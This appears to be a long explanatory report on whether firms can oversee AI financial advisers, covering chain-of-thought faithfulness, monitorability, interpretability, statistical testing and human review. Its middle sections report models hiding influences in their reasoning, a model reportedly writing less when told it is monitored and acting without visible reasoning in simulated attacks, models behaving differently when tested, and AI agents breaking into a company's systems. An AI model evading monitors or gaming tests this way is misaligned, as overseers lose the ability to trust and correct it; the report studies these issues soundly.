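In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, or metadata containing an answer. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Averaged over six kinds of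 hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity didn't explain the omissions.

Those models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint experiments on models from several developers and found wide differences between them. It also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is the part a client would read. In three models the two were almost unrelated:

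| Model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint | Answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

In all the model families, faithfulness was lower for hints that applied social pressure than for hints that involved breaking a rule. This matters for advice because clients often apply social pressure. A client might mention that a brother-in-law made a fortune in shares, and the model might then recommend Growth and justify it entirely by the client's long time horizon.

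The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how the reasoning is scored. In *Lie to Me*, overall faithfulness was 69.7% when an AI judge scored the reasoning and 82.6% under a second method that combined keyword matching with another model. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone. So faithfulness is hardest to measure for the kind of influence that a financial adviser would worry about most. Both totals are well above Anthropic's 2025 figures, but the models and scoring differ too much to conclude that better models caused the increase.

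These experiments also test only whether the model's written reasoning mentions one improper influence planted in an exam question. Reasoning that omits this hint might still describe accurately how the client's age and debts affected the advice. On long problems, the model often needs the written steps to reach the answer, and the text is then part of the process that produces it.

Investigators have found AI systems' written reasoning valuable. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, wrote that the work would have been much harder without the agents' written reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). A licensee investigating a complaint about automated advice would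 want the system's written reasoning too.

### What the licensee gets to read

A firm may not be able to get the model's full reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that users of its models normally see final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools. OpenAI withholds the reasoning itself because others could use it to train rival models without the same safeguards, and it acknowledges that the reasoning can contain information the answer leaves out. A licensee that rents such a model therefore has the answer and a summary that it cannot check against the original reasoning. In their answers, the models in the table above almost never mentioned the hint. A firm that runs an open-weight model, whose developer has released the weights for anyone to use, can store and read the full reasoning.

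The written reasoning has also become less informative in at least one leading family of models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models mostly failed when researchers told them to alter their written reasoning. The paper presented this limitation as reassuring, because a model that cannot easily shape this text is less able to use it to hide something.

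Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's "monitorability has decreased" relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's technical documentation, which describes monitorability as the extent to which a model's written reasoning contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI gave Astra more than 13,000 tasks to test whether it could alter its reasoning on instruction. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra sometimes wrote much less after researchers told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it used its tools without writing any reasoning.

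OpenAI says its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade them. It found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better behaved overall, with about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But the decline also appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and it is described as "substantial" in the documentation quoted by Gizmodo. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

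If the model writes out less of its reasoning before making a recommendation, the licensee has a practical problem because the file contains less evidence of what the recommendation was based on. The evidence doesn't show that Astra gives worse financial advice or misleads clients about it, and nobody at ABC would tell a model to hide its reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent and how they combine to produce an answer. One simple tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect a particular piece of information in those numbers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a study from the same year that used probes to show models reaching an answer early and then continuing to write reasoning as if the answer were still open. The researchers called this "Reasoning Theater", and someone reading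 only the text would have missed it.

More ambitious work traces the steps of a model's calculation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the method it had used.

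A licensee would like to run this kind of check on a recommendation. ABC might find, for example, that the client's card debt was represented inside the model but had no effect on the choice of portfolio. In 2025, however, the Anthropic researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of expert work. Methods have probably improved since, but an advice conversation can run to thousands of words.

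Access is a harder problem, because probes and tracing need the model's internal numbers, which suppliers of closed models do not normally give to customers. A licensee with an open-weight model could use these methods if it could hire people with the skills. Other licensees depend on the supplier to do the work and report the results honestly.

### Is understanding being lost?

Written reasoning is the easiest kind of explanation for a compliance officer to read, but better models may produce less of it. Inc. Russia, reporting on an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, says the newer ones increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. It attributes the loss of transparency partly to model design, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor and can sometimes match a stronger one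 that writes little, but it needs more computing power. A company that handles millions of queries could therefore give up readable reasoning to save money.

Design choices could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly so that a model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could not understand a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called on OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

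Even learning how these systems behave may be getting harder. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said, "As the models become more capable, understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

A sceptic could answer, with good evidence, that financial advice was never transparent. In *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied Canadian households that used human advisers. The adviser's identity explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than the client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and other characteristics did. The adviser's own portfolio also strongly predicted the client's. These advisers presumably explained their recommendations by the clients' needs, and many presumably believed those explanations. Firms have long accepted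 such explanations as evidence that advice was based on the client's circumstances.

This is a strong reply to anyone who demands that software explain its reasons perfectly, but it doesn't show that opaque software is as safe as an opaque human adviser. Managers have a lifetime's experience of how people go wrong, and an adviser who favours risky portfolios affects a few hundred clients, whereas one model may advise millions. Software does have the advantage that a firm can rerun a conversation with one fact changed, which wouldn't work with an adviser who remembers the client. A firm that runs these tests could learn more about why its model recommends Balanced than it ever knew about why its staff did.

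Others correctly reply that ASIC never expected staff to read code, so an employee's inability to follow billions of weights is not a valid objection. But ASIC expected staff to understand the rules instead, and a model that decides the advice itself has no equivalent list of rules. The firm has to learn how the model behaves some other way, mostly by assessing the system's results.

Mills thinks future designs are likely to make AI more explainable as well as more efficient. Progress in interpretability supports this view, but Astra is evidence against it, because it was an advance in capability that made one form of explanation worse. Mills also expects accountability to become harder to trace as models change and firms rely more on suppliers. A licensee would be unwise to approve a system today on the assumption that someone will be able to explain it later.

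### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that firms should use models people can understand instead of adding separate explanations to opaque ones. If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, the firm could use it instead of the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong for one client in ten, and the firm may not know which clients those are.

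Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. In her best-known example, a list of three rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that can draw on more than 130 factors. Her financial example comes from a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams to build an opaque model of loan defaults and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, and it performed about as well as the opaque ones.

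Her argument is persuasive for ABC's learned scorer, which uses a handful of structured answers. A formula with one weight per answer would probably predict about as well as a neural network, and staff could explain any score without calculating Shapley values. If the network predicted better, ABC could measure the gain and decide whether it justified the loss of clarity.

Rudin's argument is weaker against language models, and she limited her claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features. No short list of rules can interpret a phrase like "getting on top of it". Later research offers a partial compromise. Koh and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), trained models to predict in two stages. For a knee X-ray, the model first estimated features that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs, and then used only those features to grade the arthritis. These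 models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and a doctor could correct a feature and see the grade change. A conversational front end with a rule-based engine works similarly, but in both designs the first stage remains opaque.

Readable models may also be less helpful to the people who oversee them than Rudin's argument implies. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its output, apparently because they had more information to take in.

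## Can testing show that the advice is good enough?

If seeing a model's workings can make people worse at correcting its large mistakes, a firm might do better to judge the model by its results. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though their mechanism is still in dispute. A licensee could argue that it knows its model in the same way, from testing it.

This approach suits software. A chatbot can keep every word of every conversation, whereas a meeting with a human adviser leaves a file note. ABC can also invent 10,000 clients and have the model advise all of them before it advises a real one, which would be impractical with a new human adviser. The computing costs very little. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) put about 77,000 requests for investment advice to seven language models for roughly $160. Judging the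 answers costs more because, unless ABC trusts another AI to do it, a qualified person has to decide whether each one is good advice.

### From 48 combinations to open conversation

ABC's original tool accepted 48 combinations of answers, so a tester who had run them all knew what it would tell every future client. Testers can't have that certainty when clients can converse freely with the tool. If ten facts about a client matter and each can take five values, there are almost 10 million combinations, even before counting differences in clients' wording and randomness in the model's replies. ABC can test only a sample and infer how the tool would respond to the rest.

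Before release, an AI adviser has to be tested on invented clients, who tend to describe their finances more fully than real ones do. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to an AI adviser. People described their financial situation in 43 words on average, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. When the researchers used a structured prompt with full details and stated assumptions instead, the model relied less on rules of thumb and handled job loss better.

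A firm that tests its tool on complete, well-organised profiles will probably overrate it. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a tool that behaves well in testing may not do so with clients.

ASIC does not specify how many test cases or reviews are required, or what error rate is acceptable, so the firm has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### How much a clean sample proves

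Suppose that ABC's model gives a million pieces of advice a year. Reviewers pick 300 at random and find none that are defective, meaning that they break the law or fall below the firm's own standards. If the share of defective advice is *p*, each piece picked has a 1 − *p* chance of being sound, and the chance that all *n* pieces in a sample are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* were 2%, 300 clean files would be a freak result, with a chance of about 0.2%. At 1% the chance is about 5%, and at 0.5% it is 22%, which is nothing unusual. Statisticians conventionally draw the line where the chance falls to 5%, and call that value of *p* the 95% upper bound:

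(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean reviews, the bound is 1%, so ABC's review cannot rule out 10,000 pieces of bad advice a year, though ABC may have given none.

This assumes that reviewers notice every defect they see. If they catch only a share *s* of defects, the chance that a randomly chosen file is defective and they catch it is *p* × *s*. The clean sample limits that product to 3/*n*, so the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). If *s* is one half, 300 clean reviews are consistent with up to 20,000 defective pieces of advice.

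| Clean reviews | Hours, at 30 minutes each | Defects still possible per million if reviewers catch all | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 15,000 | 100 | 200 |

The 30 minutes is a guess, and probably too low for the thorough review ASIC wants. Even at 30 minutes per review, a bound of 0.01% takes 15,000 hours, or nine or ten people each working 1,600 hours a year. If the reviewers catch half of the defects, ABC needs 60,000 clean reviews and about 19 people.

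A firm with a million clients could manage this, since 15,000 hours comes to 54 seconds per piece of advice. It is harder for small firms because the number of reviews needed depends on the bound and hardly at all on the number of clients. A start-up that gives 20,000 pieces of advice a year would not have 30,000 files to review in that year.

The formula also requires a random sample. It makes sense for a firm to check risky files too, such as those of clients who mention debt, because it will find more defects per hour that way. But it can't use the defect rate in those files as the error rate for all its clients. If one of the 300 random files is defective, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

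Client ratings may be a poor substitute for reviews, even though clients see every piece of advice. In a user study with the models of the time, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that people seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They were more satisfied with an extroverted AI persona and felt more emotional trust in it, even though it gave them worse advice.

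### Why the result expires

ABC's reviews apply only to the model it was running and the clients who were using it at the time. Unlike a drug company, which sells the same pill it tested, ABC has to start counting clean reviews from zero when its supplier replaces the model. With four updates a year, keeping the bound at 0.01% would take 120,000 reviews and 60,000 hours annually. ABC also has to restart the count if it fixes a defect by rewriting the model's instructions, because changing one sentence can affect the model's answers on other subjects.

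Reviews of the old version are still some evidence about the new one, because the two are usually similar, but the formula can't be used to decide how much those reviews should count. ABC could run last month's conversations through the new model and send reviewers only the cases where the advice changed. This works well for a client's first message, but the client's later replies answer the old model's questions, which the new model may not have asked.

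Drift also voids the bound, but there is no update to remind anyone that the evidence may be out of date. If interest rates double in March, a clean sample from January covers only conversations held under the old market conditions. ABC has to notice the change and decide that its evidence no longer applies.

### Rare and costly mistakes

An error rate gives every defect equal weight, whether it costs the client $20 or their house. Suppose ABC's model now also advises on insurance, and in one conversation in 50,000 it tells a client to cancel their life insurance before a new policy has started, when the client has an illness that will make the new insurer refuse them. This would affect 20 clients a year, and each family could lose several hundred thousand dollars. A random sample of 300 files has a 0.6% chance of including one of these cases. Even a sample of 30,000 would probably miss them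 all.

Testers can find this kind of mistake much more easily with invented clients. If one client in 2,000 is ill and changing insurers, ABC has 500 such clients a year, and the 20 bad cases are 4% of them. A tester who invents 300 such clients should see about 12 failures. But the tester has to think of including ill people who are changing insurers, and the worst failure may be in a situation that nobody thought to test.

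A software error also tends to affect many clients at once. ASIC warns licensees that a flawed algorithm could cause widespread loss, and that their insurer may treat the losses of many clients as a single claim. A licensee could then have far less cover for those losses than it expected.

### Does the same client get the same advice?

Researchers who test financial advice rarely have a correct answer to compare it with, because reasonable advisers disagree about the right portfolio. They can still check whether the recommendation changes when they alter one detail or repeat the same request.

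When Bakshi and colleagues gave each of seven current models the same client profile twice, the recommended share of stocks changed by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average. ABC's imaginary model, which recommended different portfolios to identical clients, was much more erratic. But these tests used short profiles and asked for a single number, and a long conversation gives random variation more opportunities to affect the advice.

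The client's own inconsistency had a much larger effect. An American survey asked households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take. Among households where the same person answered both times, 41% gave a different answer the second time. The researchers gave the models details of 800 of these households, changing only the answer about risk. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

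Some of these people had really changed their minds, because a financial crisis happened between the two interviews. But the results for a second group, retested after six months with no crisis, changed by a similar amount overall.

The researchers used a formula from test theory to estimate how far the advice should have moved. The two rounds of answers had a correlation of 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth predicted 21% of the variation in them. An adviser who knows those facts should give a change in the answer a weight of (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or about a third. By this standard, the models overreacted by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. These factors depend on several assumptions and would be smaller if the answers are more reliable than the 0.47 correlation suggests. At a correlation of 0.8, which the researchers consider higher than any single question achieves, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would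 react by roughly the right amount and the other six models would still overreact.

Written rules can have the same fault. If the $7,500 client had told ABC's original tool that they would sell if the market fell, their score would have dropped from 4 to 2 and their portfolio from 60% shares to 30%. Anyone who reads the list can see that, but with a language model the firm has to run the experiment to find out. Ordinary testing can hide the problem, because a tester who sees cautious clients getting fewer shares will conclude that the model is working.

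The researchers also tried three remedies. Telling the models that answers about risk are unreliable made most models' advice steadier, but clients who had refused all risk now got 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Adding the client's answers to three more questions about investing reduced the swings for most models, but it shrank the differences between clients by about as much and made the advice more cautious. Asking the client about the changed answer worked much better. In a scripted test, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client said the new answer was a mistake. When the client confirmed the change, the advice still changed by the full amount. ASIC already expects digital advisers to query inconsistent answers, though real clients give less clear replies than a script does.

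### What does the advice depend on?

Each piece of advice can look sensible while the advice as a whole ignores most of what clients say. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied independently. They asked GPT-4o and three models from the newer GPT-5.4 family to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. To see which details mattered, they trained simpler models to predict the portfolios from the clients' details.

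In most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income accounted for very little. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse. The full-size GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. Web search made portfolios more diversified but, in the GPT-5.4 family, also more similar across clients.

A reviewer reading a single file would struggle to notice any of this, because the model may mention the client's income in its reasons but recommend what it would have recommended anyway. Ross and Lo regard such advice as unsuitable whatever the correct portfolio is. That seems too strong as a general rule. ABC's original tool chose portfolios from only two answers, which is defensible for a narrow tool if it turns away the people it doesn't suit. A firm that promises advice based on a client's whole situation would find the result harder to explain, because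 the safe harbour requires it to base every judgement on the client's relevant circumstances.

Bias is equally hard to see in a single file. Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added a line such as "I am a man". GPT-5.2 recommended a higher share of diversified stock funds when the label was male. The label accounted for about a third of the gap between the recommendations for men and women, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote. Labels for race made essentially no difference. In simulations, following the advice given to men led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than following the advice given to women.

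A licensee could run the label test on its own tool in an afternoon. Deciding what to do about the other two-thirds of the gap would be harder, because a good adviser should respond to what clients write and also ask about what they left out.

### Good enough compared with what?

The best interests duty sets no minimum score, so a firm that has measured its tool's performance still needs a benchmark. Economic theory is one possibility. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89. Nearly all of them invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Both results are in line with standard advice and improve on how the people surveyed actually behaved.

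The advice was worse on the finer points. Simulated clients who lost a job cut their spending by roughly half, about as much as their income had fallen, even when they had savings to draw on. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb that was too frugal according to the researchers' economic model. The newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave quantitatively similar results. Economists disagree about the right assumptions for such models, so advice that departs from them deserves a closer look but isn't necessarily bad.

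Human professionals are the more obvious comparison. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which 190 advisers and nine language models assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients and chose from seven portfolios. Most of the AI configurations recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. Over 20 years, the most cautious configuration would have turned £100,000 into an estimated £189,100, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would have reduced that £230,700 to £190,300.

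Some newer models took more risk than the humans, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the humans' choices. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) also found significant differences between GPT, Gemini and Llama models, so a firm can't rely on a test of another firm's model. Matching the human average would also be weak evidence that the advice is good, because a tool can do that and still give the wrong portfolio to half its clients.

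The human advisers were not an ideal standard. According to an earlier version of the study by Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, advisers who held more shares were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. The advisers were private bankers with very rich clients, and they answered the survey in late 2019 and early 2020.

Australian evidence on human advisers looks much worse. ASIC's *Review of SMSF establishment advice* (Report 824, 2025) examined 100 files in which advisers had recommended self-managed superannuation funds (SMSFs), private retirement funds that their members run themselves. In 62 files, the adviser had not shown that they complied with the best interests duty and related obligations. These included 33 of the 47 files with a record that someone had vetted the advice beforehand. The most common failing, in 58 files, was that the adviser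 had not based every judgement on the client's circumstances. In 27 files, ASIC had significant concerns that the advice would harm the client.

The 62% failure rate in ASIC's review is a poor benchmark for software, because almost any software would look good beside it and ASIC was looking for problems. ASIC used reports of misconduct, complaints data and other warning signs to choose 12 licensees and 27 advisers, and stated that it did not intend the sample to be random or representative. The SMSF Association, an industry body, also pointed out that the sample was small and targeted, according to SMS Magazine's *ASIC flags poor establishment advice* (2025). The 62 files therefore show how advice goes wrong, but they provide very little evidence of how often it does.

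ASIC did once draw a random sample, in 2018, and the result was worse. *SMSF advice needs significant improvement* reported that 91% of 250 SMSF files did not comply. Standards may have improved since, or ASIC may have assessed the files differently. Some of the 2018 failures were only in record-keeping, where software that stores every conversation should do well even if its advice is no better. Both reviews also cover one difficult kind of advice, and a simple ETF recommendation leaves less room for error.

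These experiments compared portfolios, whereas ASIC checked whole files against the law. A fair comparison of AI and human advice would give the same reviewers randomly chosen files from advisers and from software, with similar clients and nothing to show which were which.

For many people the realistic alternative is no advice. About a third of the Americans in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Even mediocre advice might leave such people better off if they followed it, but the study did not test whether they would. This is a good argument for allowing digital advice, and ASIC made a version of it in 2016. But it doesn't help a licensee defend its advice to a particular client, because the licensee owes the best interests duty to each client separately.

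## Can human reviewers catch bad advice?

A licensee owes its duty to each client separately, so it may want a person to check each client's advice. Mills lists several ways to use a reviewer: approval before a system acts, supervision while it works, and review of exceptions only. ASIC expects digital advisers to review a sample of the advice afterwards.

| Kind of review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can do | What gets through |
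|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | The conversation and the draft advice | Correct it, block it or question the client before the client acts | Whatever the reviewer misses in the time available |
| Sample afterwards | The whole file, and perhaps what the client did next | Find patterns, have the tool fixed, contact and compensate clients | All bad advice at first, and most of it for good |
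| Monitoring by exception | Cases that software flags, plus overall statistics | Take over a case or suspend the tool | Errors the software cannot detect |

If each review took 30 minutes, approving ABC's million pieces of advice a year would take 500,000 hours, or more than 300 full-time reviewers. The service would no longer be the low-cost option ASIC hoped for. Ten full-time reviewers would have just under a minute for each piece of advice.

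Monitoring by exception is much cheaper, but reviewers see only the cases the software flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions reached the target if staff checked just the flagged cases, compared with 27 if staff also carried out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases. These figures come from assumed error and detection rates, but the gap would exist in any system with blind spots. If ABC's software doesn't treat "getting on top of it" as a sign of card debt, no reviewer will see that conversation.

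### Do people improve the machine's decisions?

Having a person approve automated advice before it is sent resembles a common kind of experiment, in which a person sees an algorithm's answer and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, nearly all of this kind. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

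People and the AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns using the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to distrust the AI.

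Those experiments mostly predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, and results varied a lot between experiments. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, with limited human checking. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is some evidence that the pattern holds.

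An experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany comes closer to financial advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked them to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. The bankers earned whatever their chosen borrower repaid. Some participants had no AI, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that favoured men and Germans.

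The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often, and they often ignored both. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and on average those with AI earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to reject a machine's advice algorithm aversion. Yet the discriminatory AI shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians.

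This result is limited in an important way because the professionals saw the same facts about each applicant as the AI did, whereas an adviser reviewing a file can phone the client for more information.

In digital advice, the person who approves a recommendation is often the client, who is usually less able to judge it than a professional. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean pension savers to allocate a hypothetical balance, then showed each of them an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation at random. About 81% revised their allocation, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen. They moved about halfway, so they weren't simply obeying, but the gap between the two groups' final portfolios was still about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference.

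### How review weakens

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it causes. Errors of commission happen when someone follows wrong advice, such as when an ABC reviewer approves Balanced for a client with card debt. Errors of omission happen when someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as when a reviewer doesn't consider emergency savings because the model's output didn't mention them.

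*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes an influential 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, to limited attention. People give less attention to whatever seems to be working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found evidence of this bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

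Automation bias may be weaker among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine that found bias also did this, and their effects were much weaker. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the answer and wanted to finish quickly. ABC's reviewers are qualified advisers, which is encouraging, but with a minute per file they would have incentives rather like those of the online workers.

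Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. If one piece of advice in 200 is defective, a reviewer who reads 16 files a day will see a defect every two and a half weeks on average. If one in 10,000 is defective, the reviewer will see one about every three years. Nearly every file they read in that time will be sound, so checking will start to seem unnecessary.

Skimping on checks can even look financially sensible. Suppose a thorough check costs ABC $50 and a defect that slips through costs it $5,000 to fix. Checking saves money only if more than 1% of the advice is defective, or more than 2% if the reviewer catches half the defects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer a similar trade-off with a break-even error rate of 4.5%. In almost every review, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point. A manager with a budget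 can make the same calculation, though the result isn't evidence about how people behave. The calculation leaves out the client's losses, and the best interests duty has no exception for defects that are unprofitable to find.

Time pressure changes what the reviewer reads. A 2,000-word conversation takes about eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, before any checking. A reviewer with one minute will read a summary instead, which the model probably wrote and which leaves out anything the model missed. The full transcript also leaves out anything the client didn't mention.

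Reviewers also seldom learn whether they were right. In interviews, professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they couldn't judge how decisions had turned out without feedback on their own performance and the AI's. In financial advice, the outcome may not be clear for decades. Meanwhile, the reviewer's skills may decline, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. ABC's current reviewers learned by advising clients, but their successors may only have checked a model's work.

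Language models also write persuasively. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems competed with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. On political issues, the AI moved people's views 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. It increased donations to a charity by over three times as much as the fundraisers did. Most of its effect on political views had faded 5 to 10 months later.

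The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from the volume of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. People could barely tell when claims were false, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much they felt the other party had lied or made things up.

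Nobody in these experiments was reviewing financial advice, and a trained adviser looking for faults may be harder to sway. But the finding about accuracy is a reason for reviewers to check figures against documents rather than rely on how honest an explanation sounds.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

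Green also argues that human oversight policies do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency that would never let a poor algorithm decide alone may adopt it because a human has the final say. If something goes wrong, the human takes the blame. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief both blamed the investigators, though the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to build and use the system.

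The equivalent at ABC would be to launch a model known to overlook debts and justify it by saying that an adviser will approve every recommendation. Green would tell ABC to fix the model or not use it. For governments, his alternative is to require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before it starts.

There are good replies to parts of this argument. Green himself cites a study in which staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Experts also show weaker automation bias, which counts against a blanket claim that people can't oversee algorithms. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a study of credit decisions that human judgement is indispensable, especially in ambiguous cases. A licensee, as the provider of the advice, can't shift its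 legal duty onto the employee who approved it, though it may still discipline that employee.

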